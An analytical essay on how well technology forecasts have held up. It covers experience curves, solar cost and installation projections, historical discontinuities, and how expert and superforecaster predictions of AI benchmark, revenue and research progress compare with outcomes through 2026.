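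*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) points out that cost can follow Wright's law and a steady yearly decline at the same time. Suppose cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 10.6% a year, so the two rules give the same forecast. If cumulative production starts to double every year, Wright's law implies a fall of 20% a year. After five years, cost would be 33% of its starting value under Wright's law, compared with 57% under the old yearly trend. However, a forecaster who uses Wright's law also has to predict production.

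In 2013, Nagy and colleagues tested these and other rules on past data. Wright's law produced the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind, according to the abstract quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. This suggests that the growth rate of production rarely changed enough in these data to show which rule forecasts better across a break.

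### Testing extrapolation on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, calculated how large the errors in such forecasts should be. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift, so it changes each year by a fixed amount plus random noise. Shocks are permanent because each change starts from the current cost. Nagy and colleagues had assumed that costs fluctuate around a fixed trend line, and their short-term forecasts were less accurate.

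To forecast h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the average yearly change over the last m years and add it h times to the latest value. Let s² be the variance of the yearly noise. The next h years bring h new shocks, with a total variance of hs². The average estimated from m noisy years also has an error, with a variance of s²/m. The forecast repeats that error h times, which adds h²s²/m. The total is:

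error variance = s² × (h + h²/m)

When m is 1, the forecaster repeats the latest growth rate. With more data, the second term shrinks, but the first remains even if the forecaster knows the average growth rate exactly. If the forecaster estimates s from the same few years, errors will look larger relative to that estimate. With five years of data, the expected squared error measured this way doubles.

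Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy sources and household goods. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based only on the five most recent yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to the fact that a year of fast progress tends to follow another, and they added a correction for it. They chose the size of the correction to fit the errors, so its average fit proves little, but a single value worked for nearly all 20 horizons.

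Forecasts also became more accurate as the researchers used more past data, up to 16 years. If rates of technological improvement had often changed sharply, the older data should have made the forecasts less accurate.

But the sample is biased toward stable trends. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. Of the remaining 53, 39 are chemicals or metals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972, so it ends before the 1973 oil shock, which raised the chemical industry's costs.

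### An example with solar panels

Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years, the logarithm of their price had fallen by an average of 0.10 a year, with yearly noise of 0.15. The formula gives these forecasts, with the typical error shown as the factor by which the actual price might be higher or lower:

| Year | Forecast price per watt | Typical error, 33 years of data | Typical error, 5 years of data |
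|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

For a 2030 forecast based on 33 years of data, the error variance is 0.15² × (17 + 17²/33), or 0.58. The standard error is its square root, 0.76, which corresponds to a factor of 2.1. The correction for changes that carry over raises this factor to 2.8 and gives a 95% range for the cost of about $0.02 to $1.18. Farmer and Lafond estimate a chance of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013, compared with about 1% without the correction.

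The formula assumes that the average rate of improvement and the size of the noise never change. If the yearly fall had halved to 0.05 just after the forecast, the forecast for 2030 would be too low by a factor of 2.3, even with no noise. That change would matter more than all the uncertainty in the basic formula.

Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that some of the technologies they studied went through structural breaks. They didn't model these breaks, but the breaks contributed to the forecast errors they measured. They conclude that breaks were neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. The corrected range therefore allows for breaks like those in the sample, but not for larger ones. Farmer and Lafond also cite longer-term studies of computing showing that the rate of improvement rose over time, so a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years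 or less.

### Experts and rules on energy costs

In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists to estimate a future cost, usually with a range. In 2021, Meng and colleagues compared such estimates with forecasts based on Moore's and Wright's laws for six energy technologies. The forecasts based on these laws did better, according to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. But *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reports that both methods tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. The six technologies provide fewer than six independent tests, because they were compared over similar years and the same policies and investment affected several of them.

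Experts have made the opposite mistake about nuclear power. Farmer and Lafond cite research showing that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Costs had mostly risen, so here too the experts would have done better to give more weight to the trend.

Rules based on past costs are of little use for a technology with almost no production history. Sievert and colleagues therefore asked experts about things they could judge more reliably, such as how complex a component's design is and how much each customer's version differs, then used the record of similar technologies to turn these ratings into rates of cost reduction. When they checked the method against past costs of solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs. This is encouraging, but they designed the method after those costs were known,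 and wide ranges are more likely to overlap with actual costs.

The choice of rule also matters more for a new technology. *The structure of technological learning*, which studies equipment for making hydrogen from water, shows that reasonable versions of Wright's law can give very different projections from the same learning rate. The projections depend, for example, on whether the forecaster assumes that production in one country lowers costs in another.

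### Solar power and the International Energy Agency

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, publishes long-term scenarios every year in its *World Energy Outlook*. For about two decades, its main scenario showed yearly solar installations levelling off or falling, while actual installations rose.

| Edition of the Outlook | Projected yearly installations | What happened |
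|---|---|---|
| 2002 to 2010 | 1–5 GW in 2015 | 50 GW in 2015 |
| 2015 | Below the 2013 level until at least 2035 | 456 GW in 2023 |
| 2018 | Steady decline until 2035 | 602 GW in 2024 |

The figures for the early editions come from Unearthed's *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace. Those for the later editions come from pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics* and its *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The actual figures for 2023 and 2024 come from REN21's *Renewables 2025 Global Status Report* (2025).

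Each year the IEA raised the starting point of its solar forecast to match the latest installations but kept the projection nearly flat after that, according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*. Because the agency updated the level but not the growth rate, each new forecast was too low. Its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate over the same period, pv magazine reports, so general incompetence doesn't explain the solar errors.

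The IEA replies in *World Energy Outlook 2020* that the Outlook is "not, and has never been, a forecast". The main scenario shows the effects of policies that governments have already adopted or announced in detail. Governments, especially China's after 2007, later adopted stronger policies, which increased demand and helped lower costs.

This is a fair defence of any single edition, since a projection that assumes fixed policies isn't wrong just because the policies changed. But readers who want to know what will happen need to allow for new policies, and after several editions they had good reason to expect more of them. Policy also can't be the whole explanation, because companies that do publish forecasts made similar errors. In 2019, BloombergNEF expected 124 to 157 GW of installations in 2021, and it later raised this to 160 to 209 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate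 solar despite forecast revisions*.

Yet levelling off may now be a good forecast for solar installations. In a separate yearly report that does contain forecasts, the IEA predicted in October 2025 that installations would be close to 600 GW that year, dip slightly until 2028 and approach 700 GW in 2030 (*IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth*, pv magazine, 2025). Its latest forecast is 3,600 GW for 2026 to 2031, or an average of 600 GW a year (*IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, Touriño Jacobo, 2026). *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that additions of all renewable power combined are also set to dip in 2026. Someone who had learned from the IEA's record always to expect rapid growth might extend the 2015 to 2024 average of 32% a year and predict about 1,050 GW for 2026, which would be far too high.

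Farmer and Lafond's work also shows the risk of extrapolating production. They noted that if past growth continued, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is a small part of all energy. They had cautioned that production departs from steady exponential growth more systematically than cost does. Land, grids and demand eventually limit installations, while the cost of a panel can keep falling even when yearly sales are flat.

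### How often technologies jump

Extrapolation would be a poor method if technologies often leapt far ahead of their trends. Researchers at AI Impacts looked for such jumps in history. They collected about ninety suggested examples, partly by offering a bounty, and investigated those for which they could find enough historical data. They left around fifty unexamined or unfinished.

AI Impacts measured the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 units a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the jump is 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if they judged that it clearly broke from an established trend, since a surprising value means little when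 the earlier data are sparse or noisy.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* examined 38 trends and found that 20 had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. Only ten events produced a large and robust jump. They included the first nuclear weapons, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures. Conventional explosives had taken about a thousand years to become four times as powerful for their weight, and the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best of them.

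*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 32% of the trends studied had at least one large and robust jump. The average rate was about one jump per trend every thousand years. But the researchers looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats the 32% as an upper limit at best.

*a prior for technological discontinuities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reduces this selection problem by starting from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list. Twelve appeared to have had a big jump. If a third of those jumps proved large and robust on closer study, 8% of the technologies would have had one. In the comments, someone who worked on the AI Impacts survey replied that some entries, such as robotics, cover many technologies, so the rate for a single technology should be lower. The estimate also depends on one person's judgment, based mostly on reading Wikipedia.

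The post and the survey both suggest that a trend has very roughly a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year. At that rate, the chance over 20 years is about 2%, so someone following 50 unrelated trends should expect about one large jump in that time.

Sharp changes in the rate of progress seem to be more common. Grace found at least one such change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The intensity of the brightest artificial light, for example, grew by about 0.5% a year until the 1940s and by an average of 90% a year over the next 65 years. Grace therefore suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the link may come from the survey's method. If progress speeds up from 2 to 40 units a year and the next record comes five years later, the gain counts as a 95-year jump even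 though there was no sudden leap.

### Forecasts ten or more years old

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of old technology forecasts, which might show how well people see breaks coming, and found little to learn from them. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for instance, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear which machines would count. Others are precise, such as a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the actual figure was about 370. Even precise forecasts rarely came with probabilities, and most lack a baseline for comparison.

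Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser's employer, commissioned a new study from Mullins, who set out to score more than 400 forecasts and published the results in 2018. Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some strange scores. Forecasters in 1978 expected 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 to be registered as employed in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but Mullins marked the forecast wrong because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. Another forecast, that nuclear fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, has no date of first occurrence. Muehlhauser advises against drawing major conclusions from the results, but other researchers could score the same forecasts differently.

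The claim that rules beat experts therefore rests mainly on forecasts of costs, which are easy to measure and have long records. Few studies have tested whether people could foresee new kinds of technology decades ahead.

### When the trend itself changes

Extrapolation has done best when a cost had been falling for many years and experts expected the decline to slow without a specific reason. It does worse when the causes of the trend change. The cost of building coal plants, for example, fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980, according to research cited by Farmer and Lafond. Someone who extended the old trend would have kept predicting cheaper plants. Growth can also slow after a long run of forecasts that were too low, as happened with solar installations.

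Knowing the technology can help in such cases, and sometimes makes even a jump foreseeable. For most of history, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship or plane. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could make the crossing at about 11,000 miles per hour. Extrapolating past crossing speeds would not have predicted this jump. But a missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must already be moving at thousands of miles per hour to travel that far. Grace argues that someone who saw rockets improving faster than planes could have predicted that crossing speeds would leap once rockets had the range.

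A forecaster can also allow for a changing rate by fitting an accelerating curve, but a curve that fits the past well can still forecast badly. The steamship Great Eastern, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of the trend in the size of British warships if that trend is drawn with a steady growth rate. It was only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating curve, which fitted the past much better because the warships had been growing faster and faster. That curve reached infinite size in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

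## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, much as energy analysts did with solar power. The record of scored forecasts is short, and most of them concern benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on two difficult benchmarks. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the forecasters predicted too little progress, AI experts predicted even less, and forecasters again predicted too little in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023.

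### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a much larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred:

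| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts were clearly less wrong, but both groups considered the actual pace of progress unlikely.

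Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, so superforecasters presumably made up the difference on other subjects. The participants were not sceptical of new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

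Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Expecting little change works well on such questions, but a forecaster who does the same for AI benchmarks will make forecasts that are too low.

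### A survey that came close

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Around the beginning of 2025, 421 people predicted the best scores that AI models would reach by the end of that year. The research group Epoch AI published the results:

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Score with OpenAI's o3 model | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
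| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too high on SWE-Bench Verified, and too low on the other two. On Cybench, some respondents judged the tasks to be hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, since a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

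The good FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 had just raised the best score from 2% to 24%, and the organisers added the new scores to the survey several weeks after it opened. Respondents who saw them only had to predict further progress after the jump. The respondents were also an unusual group. They came mainly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who gave later dates for such machines forecast slightly better, though the difference could easily be chance.

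The same people's forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for biological and other weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, about the same as if they had answered 50% each time. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They overestimated public concern, however, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

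### Forecasts for 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), also run by the Forecasting Research Institute, regularly asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, compared its forecasts and others with what had happened by October 2026. Several forecasts for the end of 2026 came true early or were nearly met many months ahead:

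| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems | 14% (LEAP experts) | 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3.4 hours (LEAP experts), 3.5 hours (LEAP superforecasters) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

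Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most of the panel's but lower than the AI Digest median, even though the AI Digest group had made its forecasts months earlier and for a date a year sooner. A group that followed AI closely and expected fast progress therefore did far better on this benchmark than a panel that included people with excellent general forecasting records.

The programming result looks worse than it was. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% just after the survey closed, a score the median expert had forecast for the end of 2030. But a reader pointed out in a comment on the post that the test had only 15 problems at the time. With so few problems, one lucky solution raises the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.2 solved five, and earlier models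 had already solved three between them.

The forecasts of task length come from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. They use the 80% time horizon, a measure developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks that people have also completed, and estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The best model had a time horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey ended, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

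The experts' other answers show that they expected a sharp slowdown. Their median forecasts were 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030, which imply growth by a factor of 2.3 in eight months, then by about the same factor over the next three to four years. Medians from separate questions need not match any one person's view, however. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of tasks that leading models can complete had been doubling every four months. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours in April gives about 6.3 hours by the end of December. Todd had predicted 6 hours, and in October that forecast seemed on track.

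### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known aggressive forecast is AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress then speeds up dramatically. The forecasters meant it as the most likely course of events, though their median forecast was later. Todd cites their estimate that AI has progressed 70% to 90% as quickly as in the scenario, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, though slightly too fast. At 80% of the scenario's pace, an event it placed two years after publication would happen six months late. AI 2027 underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

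Naam (2026) reaches nearly the opposite verdict in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* by looking at work inside AI companies instead of benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, AI in the scenario could complete tasks more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own research work. Estimates based on benchmark scores were also 33 to 41 times too long. Real projects are messier than test tasks, and their results are often harder to judge. According to Newsroom America, METR found a similar weakness when it asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

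Forecasters can underestimate benchmark scores and still overestimate how much work those scores translate into. But customers were paying for AI much sooner than forecasters expected, which complicates this picture.

### Mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054, according to Todd. AI appears to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems in September 2026: the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid flow. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

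Forecasts made much closer to the event were hardly better. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

Todd gives two reasons for the miss. FrontierMath scores rose faster than expected, and the gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas was smaller than Todd had assumed. The second mistake is about what a benchmark score means, so a perfect forecast of the score would not have corrected it. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". But one correct prediction is weak evidence that Schmidt would be right again.

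### The wider economy

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or total employment by now, and none has appeared. This was a fairly easy forecast, because someone who expected AI to stop improving in 2024 would have made it too. The lack of a large effect does count against anyone who expected rapid gains on benchmarks to change the whole economy within a year or two. Forecasters slightly underestimated AI use at work. Most expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%.

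### Faster progress since 2024

If AI progress sped up, forecasts that extended the earlier trend would have been too low even if forecasters had measured that trend perfectly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than 14 months later, scores 150. At the old pace, that 20-point gain would have taken two and a half years, until the end of 2026.

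Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more formally, using four measures of AI capability: ECI, METR's time horizons, and two indexes the researchers built, one from mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a programming benchmark. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, predicted the following months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. For all but the WeirdML index, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

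WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and AI companies have not trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where developers can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. The break may be much smaller for other kinds of work.

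Some curves that keep getting steeper predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. The data therefore support a break in 2024, but they can't distinguish a single change of pace from continuing acceleration. These two possibilities lead to similar forecasts over a few months but very different ones over several years.

Time horizons are hard to compare because the difficulty of a task doesn't rise evenly with its length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of any apparent change in the pace of progress could come from models crossing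 the easy range. The overall growth rate seems more reliable than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

### A second acceleration?

Progress at Anthropic may have sped up again in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that its models' capabilities had since improved about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the speed-up. Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI speeds up AI research, writes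 in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the effect was much larger than he had expected. Outsiders can't check the finding well. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If each company's single speed-up came from adopting the same training method, there is no need to assume that AI is now speeding up its own development. The method would give no further boost now that both companies have adopted it, whereas a feedback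 loop in which AI speeds up its own development could keep raising the pace.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's training records show a much sharper break in early 2026. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and measure its errors as loss, so lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record and proposed it as a shared measure of progress. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

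The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was released almost three years earlier. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the drop is a one-time catch-up, and extrapolating the new rate will overestimate future progress. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement error. The figures cover only 13 models, tested on a small sample of OpenAI's own code.

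Loss also leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) raises this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, while publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Ivanov gives one estimate of how much it matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight models with the same loss, ECI scores still rose over time, about half as fast as the best score among all open-weight models.

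OpenAI's loss did not show the acceleration of 2024, when the company's gains came mostly from later training. In 2026, by contrast, a break appears in OpenAI's loss but not in ECI or an index of METR's own, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. For now, the evidence for a break in 2024 is fairly strong, at least for mathematics and programming, but the evidence for another in 2026 is mixed.

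### Why the forecasts were too low

Todd blames three mistakes for the forecasts that underestimated progress. One was betting on a partial return to the old trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress would last, so Todd often chose a forecast halfway between the two trends. On the ECI scale, that means 11.5 points a year instead of 8 or 15. By the end of 2026, such a forecast would be off by about 6 points, too low if the fast trend continued and too high if the slow one returned.

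That was a sensible hedge for someone who considered the two trends equally likely. It became less sensible as the fast trend continued, and Todd had dropped it by the end of 2025. In the spring of 2026, the LEAP experts' forecasts of task length still implied a slowdown. The panel's long-range views have also changed only modestly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the level of impact that experts expected AI to have by 2040 rose by 0.2 on a ten-point scale, while the level that superforecasters expected rose by 0.4.

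Todd's second mistake was reading benchmark scores on the wrong scale. Scores tend to rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%, so steady progress in ability can take a model from 2% to 4%, and later from 10% to 20%. A better scale uses the odds of a correct answer, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved. Suppose that at the end of 2025, with FrontierMath at 40%, someone had extended the past year's progress to September 2026. The forecast would have depended on the scale, and on whether the starting score for the year included o3:

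| Score at the end of 2024 | Extending the gain in points | Extending the growth in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (without o3) | 69% | 90% |
| 24% (with o3) | 52% | 54% |

The actual score was 94%. A forecast using odds comes close to this only if the forecaster treats the o3 jump as part of the trend. Otherwise, using odds makes almost no difference. The forecaster would therefore have needed both to use the better scale and to judge whether such jumps would continue.

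The third mistake was giving too little weight to further acceleration. This isn't needed to explain the miss on task length, since a steady four-month doubling time would have given a good forecast, but revenue growth did accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Epoch AI notes that many AI Digest respondents had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year. Even from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion for the end of 2025.

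But total revenue can accelerate without any company growing faster, just as total COVID-19 cases can start to rise when a new variant overtakes an old one. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. At the end of 2024, their annualised revenues were about $5.5 billion and $0.9 billion. Multiplying the first by 3.5 and the second by 10 gives $28 billion for the end of 2025, close to the actual $30.4 billion. If both rates continued, total revenue would grow 4.4-fold in the first year and 5.6-fold in the second. A forecaster could have anticipated much of the acceleration by projecting the companies separately, although Anthropic was far from certain to keep growing tenfold.

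### How much the misses prove

Alexander reports that some forecasting experts see no special problem with AI forecasts. A good forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to something that happens, and several AI surprises may have a single cause. A shared cause weakens the evidence from the four results of the 2022 tournament. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, so the evidence would favour the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models helped with all four. If the results were so closely linked that the least likely one would happen only along with the others, the chance of all four would be 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, and the evidence would favour the experts by less than 4 to 1.

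This is a good defence of a single round of forecasts but a weaker defence of a series, because forecasters learn of each miss before making their next forecast and can correct for it. Forecasters underestimated progress in Steinhardt's two contests, the 2022 tournament and the LEAP panel's benchmark forecasts. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, four underestimates in a row would happen once in 16 times. That is suggestive but not conclusive, particularly as people are more likely to write about surprising results. The AI Digest survey also shows that forecasters don't always underestimate progress.

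These short-range results also don't settle who is right about the longer term. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

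## Whether past breaks are a guide to an AI transition

Few forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy can be checked yet, so people who argue about it mostly compare AI with earlier changes. Some compare it with electricity, which took decades to transform industry. Others compare it with the start of farming and of modern industry, after which the world economy grew many times faster. But if AI takes over AI research, both comparisons may be of little use.

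### AI as the next electricity

Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1920 electric motors drove only about half of American factory machinery. Factories that electrified early gained little at first, as the technology publisher O'Reilly notes. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

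The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy just as slowly, over decades. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes between inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting people to adopt the products. Different things limit the speed of each stage, so faster invention doesn't necessarily bring faster adoption. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) gives the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. If discovery takes two years and trials take eight, making discovery ten times faster only cuts the total from 10 years to 8.2.

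Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence that adoption is slow is now dated. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But they add that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to select the model automatically, so part of the barrier was having to choose the model from a menu. AI companies' revenue has since grown several-fold a year, and oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the claim that people are adopting AI no faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

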